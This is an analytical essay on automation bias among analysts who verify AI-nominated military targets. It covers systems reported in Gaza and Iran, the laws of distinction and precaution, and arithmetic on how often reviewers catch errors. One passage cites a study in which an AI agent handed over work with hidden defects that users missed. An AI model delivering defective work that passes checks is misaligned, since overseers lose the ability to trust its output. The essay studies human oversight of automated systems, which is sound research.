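# Automation bias when analysts verify machine-nominated targets

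## How a machine-nominated target is checked, and the errors a check can make

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. It has become a military problem because armed forces now use software that proposes people, buildings and vehicles for attack. Before a commander approves a strike, an analyst (the reviewer) examines the proposal, called a machine nomination. This check, called verification, should establish that the software has identified the target correctly and that the force may lawfully attack it. Militaries say that verification keeps their strikes lawful and accurate. Whether it does depends on how often reviewers notice the software's errors, and on whether they are able to notice them at all.

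Software of this type is a decision-support system, which gives a person information, scores or recommendations but does not itself fire. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" presumes a benefit, when some of these systems appear to diminish the human role.

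### From collected data to a commander's decision

Armies organise targeting in different ways. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction from the most senior US officers, gives a detailed public account of one process, with eight steps from first nomination to maintaining a prioritised list. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes its warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies". In the instruction, commands, services and agencies nominate targets. When software proposes the target, data collection and scoring come before the nomination.

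For example, before software labels a shop in a contested town a weapons store, drones film the street, satellites photograph the roof, other equipment records phone locations and intercepts calls, and informants send in reports. The reviewer has no part in collecting this information. Other people decide which streets to watch and for how long, which affects how much anyone will know about the shop's ordinary customers.

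The software then compares the data with patterns it has drawn from past examples. If crates arrive at night in a van that also visits known depots, for instance, the shop may get a high score. Developers have already chosen the examples, and someone has set the score above which an entry goes on the list. The reviewer may see the score, but it does not show which examples shaped it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, describes how one complex system can combine several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output. The user is then left to judge only whether to rely on the system.

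The reviewer sees a list of nominated targets, often in order of priority. As Blanchard and Bruun observe, software that ranks targets influences which ones people see and concentrate on. The reviewer does not see the buildings that scored below the cut-off, so cannot easily compare the shop with others that the software did not nominate.

In the US process, the reviewer opens an electronic target folder that holds the evidence. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* explains that the folder should show that a building is, say, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. The nomination first goes through an independent quality check, and if it fails, it goes back to whoever proposed it, with reasons. Intelligence specialists then vet the target, judging how accurate the supporting intelligence is and how confident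 the force can be about the target's function. A good folder lets the reviewer see images, reports and their sources. If the folder holds only what the software used, the reviewer can only reread the machine's evidence, which is a much weaker test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders skip vetting but advise against it.

Lawyers and operations staff take over at the step the US military calls validation. A legal adviser advises whether the target satisfies the law of war and suggests limits under the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may fire. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Specialists in collateral damage estimate the harm to people and property nearby. All of them work largely from the description they receive. If the shop is listed in the folder as a weapons store, the lawyer considers whether the force may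 attack a weapons store there, and the damage specialists consider who lives upstairs. Intelligence staff are responsible for establishing what the shop really is, and they are supposed to have done so already.

A commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, then decides. In US terms the shop becomes a "target" only at this point, and it needs a second approval, for engagement, before anyone strikes it. The commander receives a finished case with several approvals attached. If they all rest on the same folder, they amount to at most one confirmation of the shop's identity, though they can look like several independent ones.

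### Planned and fleeting targets

The full sequence suits planned targets, such as a headquarters or a depot, which staff can check over hours or days within an operation that may take weeks or months to prepare. Staff have minutes to check a fleeting target, such as a rocket launcher that has just left its shelter, and an air-defence crew has seconds to check an incoming missile. In military doctrine, planned attacks are deliberate targeting, and attacks on targets that turn up during current operations are dynamic targeting. US doctrine calls for the same rigour in both, but allows for staff knowing less about a fleeting target before they fire. A reviewer with ten minutes cannot wait for a second agency's opinion and may have little more than a live video feed and the software's label.

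Holland Michel reports estimates that software could cut a search and analysis from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. A large number of nominations can also shorten checks. A depot that will stand in the same place for a month can still get a two-minute check if two hundred other entries are waiting. Much of the controversy over Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly nominated suspected militants in Gaza, and over the US military's Maven Smart System concerns this kind of time compression. The ICRC argues that commanders should preserve time for deliberation, and notes that US Army guidance treats "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

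### The legal duty to verify

The relevant law begins with distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. (Military writers often use "discrimination" for how well a force does this.) Article 48 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as military only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. The shop's status therefore depends on its present use, and crates of rifles that left a month ago do not make it a target today. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but Blanchard and Bruun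 also cite the ICRC's list of customary rules, which bind states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is not civilian, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, taking military considerations into account, so a staff with a week must check more than a crew with thirty seconds. If there is still doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Neither rule sets a minimum review time or a tolerable error rate. The ICRC holds that people, not software, must make these determinations, and that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to be enough. It allows that such systems can help commanders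 weigh all the available information, if designers and users take proper care.

### Three ways for the machine to be wrong

The first kind of machine error is wrong identity, where the software attaches the right label to the wrong person or thing. Face matching is the clearest case. A matching algorithm returns a likelihood, never a yes or no, and Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, notes that dust, bad light and awkward camera angles make matches in a war zone less dependable. Even a small error rate produces many false matches in a large population. In her example, a system that wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of 200,000 people would produce 200 false targets (she prints 2,000, an arithmetic error). A reviewer who has both photographs on the screen can sometimes see that the faces differ. But the software picks candidates because they resemble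 the wanted man, so the mistakes that reach the reviewer will tend to be lookalikes. When the software identifies a suspect by phone number, the reviewer's screen looks the same whether the suspect or his cousin now carries the phone.

Out-of-date data cause a different failure. The software was right about the shop in March, but by June the shop sells vegetables. A reviewer can catch this only if the screen shows the date of each piece of evidence. Even then, an old date shows only that the facts may have changed, so someone has to look again. Under a Joint Chiefs of Staff procedure, each command sets a cut-off date for the intelligence behind its targets, and a target whose evidence has passed that date comes off the list. However, the Joint Chiefs ask for fresh vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in the target's function. The software's training examples can also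 become outdated as adversaries change their habits and try to deceive, and nothing on the reviewer's screen shows when this has happened.

An overly broad category is the hardest of these errors to spot from a desk. Andersin describes how a system could label a man as taking part in hostilities because he shares enough characteristics with someone who already has that label. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that builds target lists in a similar way, from correlations in people's daily movements and habits. According to the ICRC, such patterns can sweep in police officers and others who carry weapons legitimately. In these cases the man's identity is correct, the data are fresh, and a reviewer who checks each fact, such as whether he carries a rifle or made certain phone calls, will find it true. The error is in inferring from those facts that he belongs to an armed group, and whoever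 set the category made that inference before the entry existed. A single entry gives little cause for suspicion, but someone who knows the town, or who reads many entries together, might grow suspicious when half the list turns out to be police.

### What the check can get right and wrong

A nomination is either right or wrong. The reviewer can accept it, reject it, or postpone the choice by asking for more information.

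| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination is right | Correct acceptance: a lawful target goes forward | False rejection: the force passes up a lawful target |
| Nomination is wrong | Missed error: a wrong target goes forward to the commander | Catch: the wrong target goes no further |

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong nominations the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones the reviewer rejects. If 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 correct ones has a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false rejection rate of 10 per cent. Either rate alone can mislead. For example, a reviewer who rejects every nomination has a catch rate of 100 per cent.

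The table covers only what the software nominates. Andersin explains that a high threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, and that a low threshold does the reverse. The people who set the threshold therefore decide how many wrong nominations reach the reviewer and how many real targets never appear on the list. Checking the list cannot recover those missed targets.

Research on automation distinguishes two errors that people make with a machine's help, both defined in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the reviewer accepts the vegetable shop as a weapons store. An omission error is missing something because the machine gave no alert, as when the software raises no warning about a family in the flat above the shop and the reviewer therefore never looks at the footage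 of the stairs. An omission error can happen even when the nomination is right.

A reviewer can miss an error without automation bias. Holland Michel's analysis suggests that users of complex systems may be willing to question an output but unable to, because nothing available to them exposes the fault. In the strict sense, automation bias means giving too little weight to contrary evidence that the reviewer had or could easily have found. The two problems need different remedies, since more vigilance may help a reviewer who ignored a clear photograph but not one whose screen showed only accurate information and a bad category.

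The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting machine advice that is right or as good as the human alternative. In their study of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, Kahn and colleagues describe a case in which bias against the automation led to harm. In targeting, aversion can cause false rejections, but a false rejection can also have a better reason. A reviewer who rejects a nominated man because two sources disagree about his identity may be applying the rule on doubt, even if the man later proves to be a combatant.

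## Four views of what human verification is worth

Few people in the debate over machine-nominated targets deny that a human approves each strike. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) compared press reports about Israel's targeting software with the Israeli military's own account. He found that the two largely agree on what the software does, and that both place a person between its output and the strike. They differ on how much that person does. Four views have formed in response to this disagreement, and each depends on a factual claim that someone could in principle check.

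### Trained people keep the strikes accurate

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has made the fullest official case for human verification. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that its Lavender system had nominated 37,000 Palestinian men, and that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each before approving. In a statement covered by The Washington Times (2024) on 3 April, the IDF denied using artificial intelligence that "identifies terrorist operatives" and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives oblige analysts to "conduct independent examinations" and verify that each target meets the legal definitions, and that commanders then weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

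In June the IDF (2024) published a longer account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*. Under the procedure it describes, only a trained and authorised analyst may identify a target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. Habsora, the Israeli software known in English as the Gospel, suggests buildings and other objects for the analyst to study. If it suggested the shop from the earlier example, the analyst could not propose the shop as a target on that suggestion alone and would first have to examine its basis. Similarly, a man's presence in Lavender cannot be the sole ground for treating him as a combatant.

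The IDF also claims that the software improves the human work. It says the tools give reviewers faster and more complete access to intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed, and that this reduces the risk of errors. It told the Washington Post, in a story the NZ Herald carried, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

Tal Mimran, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who has taken part in meetings that weigh proposed targets, explains why this might be so. Interviewed for *Targeting Tomorrow*, a magazine article from AFCEA, an American association of military communications and intelligence professionals, he says an air force uses up its best targets in the first three or four weeks of a war. He says human teams cannot replace them fast enough, so "you settle in terms of intelligence", and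 he has seen weaker targets lead to violations of the law. He estimates that the Gospel produces about 200 targets in a week to ten days, which would take 20 to 30 officers about 300 days, and that the two-hundredth is about as good as the first. If he is right, an army without the software would attack more civilians by mistake as the war went on, but he offers no measurement of target quality.

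Some military lawyers defend the check from experience. Cox, a former judge advocate, replied to Elliott in a comment below his article. Cox took part in thousands of legal reviews of target files and often found problems that someone without his specialised experience would have missed. He says that raising them prevented several strikes that would certainly have killed or injured civilians. He also thinks good training teaches commanders and staff to notice legal problems themselves and bring them to the lawyer. His examples come from late in the US campaign in Afghanistan, which he says was nowhere near the scale of the fighting in Gaza, and he does not say that software had proposed any of those targets.

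American commanders have made a similar case about the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). In the Jewish World Review's copy of that story, Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, says AI does the initial screening of data and frees analysts for higher-level analysis and verification. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes his commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promising that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April Cooper told reporters at the Pentagon that humans are "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

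Lawyers add that the software does not change the legal duties. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) summarises Megan Ezekannagha's article on US Army fire against enemy artillery. Ezekannagha argues that AI systems, "properly employed", can strengthen compliance with the law by improving target validation.

All of this assumes that reviewers follow their procedures in wartime and have evidence beyond whatever produced the nomination. The official statements describe the procedures but give no catch rate and no count of the nominations that reviewers turned down. Mimran says, in remarks that Elliott reports, that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject proposed targets and send them back. That suggests a working check, though outsiders don't know how often it happens. The IDF's wording on independent evidence is looser than it first appears. The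 analyst must examine the sources behind a Habsora suggestion, and additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant", so an analyst who decided that nothing else was relevant could comply by rereading the machine's evidence.

### Volume and speed turn the check into a formality

Critics first question the information that reviewers receive. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on "faulty data and inexact approximations". In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Antonio Coco points out that involving a person does not always prevent the machine's errors. Coco distinguishes automation bias from complacency, in which operators trust the machine so much that they become less watchful. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint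 Targeting Cycle*, an article on the law of targeting, lists speed, system error and cognitive bias as things that can distort oversight.

Even an unbiased analyst cannot check a man's identity in the time it takes to read his name and look at a photograph. Elliott uses the IDF's own announcements to argue that reviewers were short of time. About 100 hours into its air campaign in October 2023, the IDF said it had struck 3,600 targets, or roughly 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that the responsible headquarters had no more than about 50 military lawyers. Allowing for shifts, other duties and lawyers not yet called up, Elliott estimates that perhaps ten were working on targets at any time. He finds it implausible that so few could review diligently at that pace, in a country full of grief and anger.

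Elliott's own figures leave about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target, if each target needed one lawyer and the lawyers did nothing else. That is not much time to make a new estimate of who might be inside a building, but it is much more than 20 seconds. He also grants that the IDF had probably validated some of the targets before the war, such as known rocket launch sites. The calculation is better evidence that the lawyers were overstretched than that they approved targets without real review.

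Critics also doubt that staff spend the time they save on checking. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, quoted by Elliott, write that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that Israel's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy. Downey, who writes on algorithmic warfare, thinks the demand for faster decisions has pushed people towards the margins of target recognition. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from a Canadian policy institute, urges governments to ask how AI shapes what commanders see and how quickly they act, a wider concern than individual reviewers' mistakes. Admiral Cooper gave the critics some support when he said that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, though he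 did not say whether checking was one of them.

Mimran and Gal Dahan describe an Israeli tool called Fire Factory as combining target development with the choice of weapons. Elliott calls this a collapse of the firewall between intelligence staff, who say what a place is, and operations staff, who plan how to hit it. He fears that without the firewall, people who want to strike will shape the judgement of what they are striking. Cox disagrees. In his experience intelligence and operations staff work side by side in joint cells, and he thinks separating them would make targeting worse and put more civilians at risk. The disagreement matters for verification because a check by someone who wants the strike to go ahead is weak, but a check by someone who has never spoken to the intelligence staff may be no stronger.

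Elliott does not think the software is wrong in itself. He writes that its lists might be a useful starting point if there were enough analysts to investigate each entry. He suggests that the IDF built the tools to help its staff, and that the tools became a "digital check-in-the-box" in the rage after Hamas's attack.

The critics' case depends on the claim that targets were nominated faster than reviewers could examine them, so that reviewers approved targets they had not examined. Much of the support for this comes from unnamed intelligence sources, whom Cox thinks scholars should treat with extreme caution. Human Rights Watch's release *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* acknowledges that nobody has been able to document when and where the military uses the tools, or how far it combines them with other intelligence. *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), a survey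 of expert responses from the Lieber Institute at West Point, notes that the IDF had not disclosed how long its legal reviews take. Without that information, experts gave different accounts of the review process. Mimran and Dahan say the software handles only the first step and that other people then examine each target separately. If so, a twenty-second review by one person would be a small part of the whole check, provided the later examiners use information beyond what that person saw.

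### People distrust machines more than they defer to them

Many of these critics assume that reviewers lean towards the machine's answer. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech dispute this. Writing alone in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), who teaches law, says scholars repeat the assumption so often that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom", although nobody yet knows whether it holds in practice. He says they also overlook algorithm aversion. Research outside the military suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in deciding whether to bomb a house.

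*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law review article, discusses several plausible reasons for such reluctance, including the wish to keep control, moral or emotional qualms, belief in people's unique skills, and aversion to risk. An officer looking at the file on the shop might want to make the choice himself, or might think it indecent for software to pick out people to kill. He might also believe that an analyst who knows the town would notice something the software had missed.

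The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a project that three researchers began with two possibilities in mind. Decision-makers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. The researchers' paper, *Black Box Warfare*, appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. They report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" among Israeli military personnel, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

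This argument against the critics holds only if two further things are true. Soldiers who hesitate in an experiment must also hesitate in a war, with a long queue of nominations and a commander waiting. They must also distrust wrong nominations more than right ones, since general wariness would raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Willingness to approve a strike is therefore an indirect measure of whether verification works. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations and asks for research into the conditions under which reliance on AI rises or falls.

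He also does not think that accurate reviewers would remove the danger. With Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, he argues that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, and that armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike every target. He imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Even if reviewers confirmed every target correctly, the destruction would be far greater than before, with no violation of the law.

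Shereshevsky and Shany consider responses such as presuming a software-assisted strike illegal when the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that it would be hard to define a high-value target, and that the enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. As he says, the argument is theoretical, but the harm it describes would not show up in any catch rate.

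### The organisation decides how good the check is

Other writers think it is a mistake to ask how people in general behave with machines. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the individual user, the design of the system, and the organisation that sets the rules. If the organisation matters most, human verification of the same software's nominations could be excellent in one army and worthless in another.

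Their example comes from commercial aviation. Airbus's software prevents pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing's pilots can override the software's warnings. Both companies have strong safety records, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that either philosophy can work if a manufacturer applies it consistently in design, training and operation. But Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 Max without adequately telling pilots about it, and two crashes followed, killing 346 people.

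The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis missile defence systems can both find, track and fire on an incoming threat with no human action. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics faulted its training for "rote drills". The Navy, by contrast, assigns several qualified sailors to identify a radar track, even when Aegis is running automatically, and warns in one training manual that the equipment used to tell friend from foe may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who judged that a semi-automatic system operated by poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". The psychologist John Hawley came to a similar view of Patriot after studying its shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

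The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress.

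Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made the argument more bluntly about Gaza. In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), he blamed any failures on people working to "the wrong rules" rather than on faulty software. He also warned against jumping to conclusions while the Israeli military refused independent access to its system, a caution that applies to his own diagnosis too. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that AI should increase the need for people who can decide which data to collect and which predictions to make, because reliable data are scarce in war and problems are ambiguous. An opinion piece, The Insider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, puts responsibility on the officials who choose the suppliers, the systems and the tasks.

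This view assumes that rules, staffing, training and tempo differ enough between forces to change how many errors reviewers catch, and that commanders can improve them without giving up the advantage they bought the software for. Case studies cannot establish the size of the effect, because Patriot and Aegis crews work in different places against different threats, and too few accidents have occurred to separate the influence of doctrine from that of circumstance. Kahn and colleagues also put time pressure, workload and stress outside the scope of their paper, although critics of targeting in Gaza see those pressures as most of the problem.

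### Where the four views part

The views conflict most directly over whether reviewers defer to the machine or distrust it, though both sides could be partly right. If distrust grows with the number of civilians at risk, as Shereshevsky and his colleagues report, a reviewer might argue at length over a strike on an apartment block and then approve forty routine entries with little scrutiny. Admiral Cooper's position requires reviewers to trust the software when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which is more demanding than either habit.

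The IDF and its critics disagree about how much time and independent evidence reviewers have. More time would help a reviewer only if there were more evidence to examine. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, a former senior military official said that intelligence reports to commanders often did not make clear whether information came from human sources or from AI. "Everything was treated as the same," another said. Even a careful analyst looking for a second source could therefore find the machine's own conclusion in a different document and mistake it for confirmation.

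Supporters of better displays hope that reviewers who can see why the software chose a target will judge the choice more accurately. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between participants' willingness to approve strikes based on human intelligence and on AI. Participants may have been judging better, or they may only have become more comfortable approving strikes. Steven Rogers, a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, told AFCEA's magazine that AI systems are "notoriously bad at knowing when they're bad", which is a reason to worry about displays that rely on the system's own estimate of its confidence. Displays can also show too much. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2009 Air France crash, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to understand that the aircraft had stalled.

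Officials rely on the fact that a named commander answers for each strike. Pessimists reply, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, that soldiers who can blame a machine when something goes wrong have less reason to take care. Mimran defends the Israeli process but says staff may come to feel that "if you don't follow the system, you need to explain why". If officers must justify rejecting a nomination but not accepting it, cautious ones will tend to accept, and holding them more strictly accountable could make this worse.

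Sources disagree about whether experience makes people better at catching errors. Through thousands of reviews, Cox learned to find problems that others missed. Kahn and colleagues, summarizing the same study, say that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and Rogers fears that people with too much confidence in the AI's early work will miss anomalies they would normally find. Training itself may produce that confidence. Gary Beckett, a retired US fighter pilot, expects operators to trust a machine highly if it has performed as expected in training, and an exercise in which the software is always right would teach them to trust it that way.

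The four views lead to different remedies. Critics of the tempo in Gaza would slow it down and add analysts. Kahn and colleagues regard automation bias as tractable and recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design and regular review of an organisation's policies. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American policy group, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators cannot solve. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a military has fielded a system, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. If ARI is right, a force that discovers in the middle of a war that its reviewers are missing errors can do little except slow down or stop using the software.

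## How much error a human check can remove

All four views depend on the unpublished catch rate. Arithmetic can still establish what a given rate would achieve. Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, c the catch rate and r the false rejection rate. Reviewers approve a fraction 1 − c of the wrong nominations and a fraction 1 − r of the right ones. The share of approved targets that are wrong is therefore

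e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are errors, and reviewers mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the lawful ones. They then approve 855 lawful targets, plus any of the 100 errors they fail to catch.

| Catch rate | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
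| 60% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

In the first row, reviewers reject 50 nominations, but the share of wrong targets stays at 10 per cent because they reject correct and wrong nominations at the same rate. Officials who report that staff sometimes reject nominations have therefore not shown that the check works. If the catch rate were lower than the false rejection rate, the approved list would contain a higher share of wrong targets than the software's original list. That could happen if the software's mistakes look more like typical targets than the real targets do.

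Few studies measure both rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that grades teaching videos, then had experts check it. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct outputs. In the example, those rates would leave 56 wrong targets among 866, or 6.5 per cent. The experts caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest, so a catch rate depends on the mix of errors as well as on the reviewer.

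### What the evidence could reveal

To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence that conflicts with the nomination, and must then notice the conflict and act on it. The catch rate is therefore roughly v × n, where v is the share of wrong nominations that the available evidence could expose, and n is the chance that the reviewer notices and acts when it could. (The product leaves out the few hidden errors that a reviewer rejects by luck.)

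Suppose the evidence could expose 40 of the 100 wrong nominations, and reviewers act on three-quarters of those, catching 30. Inattentive reviewers with complete evidence would also catch 30 if they acted on 30 per cent of all the errors. Perfect vigilance would remove every error when the evidence is complete, but with the limited evidence it would catch only 40 and leave 6.6 per cent of approved targets wrong.

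*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) makes a similar separation in a simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In the simulation, software flags suspicious cases and officials correct them. When the software flagged every error it could in principle detect, instead of 60 per cent of them, the number of jurisdictions that met the study's goal rose only from 17 to 21. Adding ordinary human review, which can find errors in cases the software has not flagged, brought the number to 25 even with the weaker software. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions, but the reason for them is general, because flagging more of the errors that software can detect does not catch the kinds it cannot.

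A reviewer who has only the machine's own data can catch mistakes of interpretation, as when the software labels a water tank a fuel tank and the photograph plainly shows otherwise, but not mistakes in the data.

People may also share the software's mistakes of interpretation. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding by two of its authors that people and face-recognition software tend to err on the same pairs of faces. If so, a reviewer would find many of the machine's false matches convincing too. But in the same earlier work, when the researchers placed the software's errors on pairs that people find easy, participants did no better with its help than when the errors fell on hard pairs.

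People can check a machine's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Many had run generic checks that could not have distinguished good work from bad, and some had evidence of the defect but misread it.

### Many reviewers, one source

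The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how several checks can rest on one mistake, although no software nominated the target. An intelligence officer looking for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency used a method that gives only approximate positions. It led him to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), given to Congress by its then director, George Tenet, explains how the reviews missed this. Three CIA meetings considered the nomination without questioning the method. Military reviewers compared the coordinates with those that an analyst had entered in a database, which Tenet called a "circular process". Staff also looked for protected sites nearby, but every database still placed the embassy at its old address some four miles away. Nobody asked the American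 officials who had served in Belgrade and knew the embassy had moved.

One officer did doubt the target. He had learned of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing a few years earlier that the headquarters stood a block away. Three days before the strike, he telephoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found supporting information, but he left for training before he could pass it on. When he called again, the aircraft was on its way. In the formula, his memory raised v because it came from outside the file, but the error still went through, since n includes getting someone to act.

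Something similar seems to have happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. At least 168 people died, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, yet the database still listed it as a naval facility. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI* that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, although an internet search could have turned up the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes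 that the Pentagon has not released its full investigation. Public reporting does not establish that software proposed the school.

### What a second reviewer adds

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates the most that a second checker could add. If one person finds 70 per cent of faults, two whose errors are independent will together find 91 per cent, and three will find 97.3 per cent.

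Reviewers who check the same file can catch only the errors that file could expose. If it could expose half of the wrong nominations, one reviewer who acts on 70 per cent of those catches 35 per cent of all errors. A second reviewer who independently does the same raises the total to 45.5 per cent, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 50 per cent. Giving the second reviewer a separate source that could expose half of the errors hidden from the first would raise that limit to 75 per cent. If either reviewer can block a target, false rejections also increase.

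Cymek also tested pairs. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. People working alone found 40 per cent of the letters. Pairs whose members searched separately found 71 per cent between them, slightly more than the 65 per cent expected if their misses were independent. A second checker can clearly help. But every letter was there to find in its image, and a target folder may not contain the evidence needed to catch an error.

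In a second experiment, Cymek showed the later inspector the scripted marks of a highly reliable partner. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for those who went first. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, they found about as many letters as people working alone, so they had not stopped looking. Effort dropped much more in earlier studies that gave participants other work at the same time, and those conditions are closer to a busy targeting cell. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which having people search together in pairs did not reduce misses of rare items.

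A second reviewer helps most with random lapses. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes these from misses that recur whenever an item appears in the same place in the same scene. A second reviewer may well repeat the recurring misses.

### Errors that seldom appear

If the software is fairly accurate, wrong nominations will be rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that searchers miss an item far more often when it seldom appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making the item rarer can, by itself, raise the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40.

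*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the effect in routine hospital screening. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one batch. The hospital's radiologists had missed a much higher share of the cancers in their routine work than these six did.

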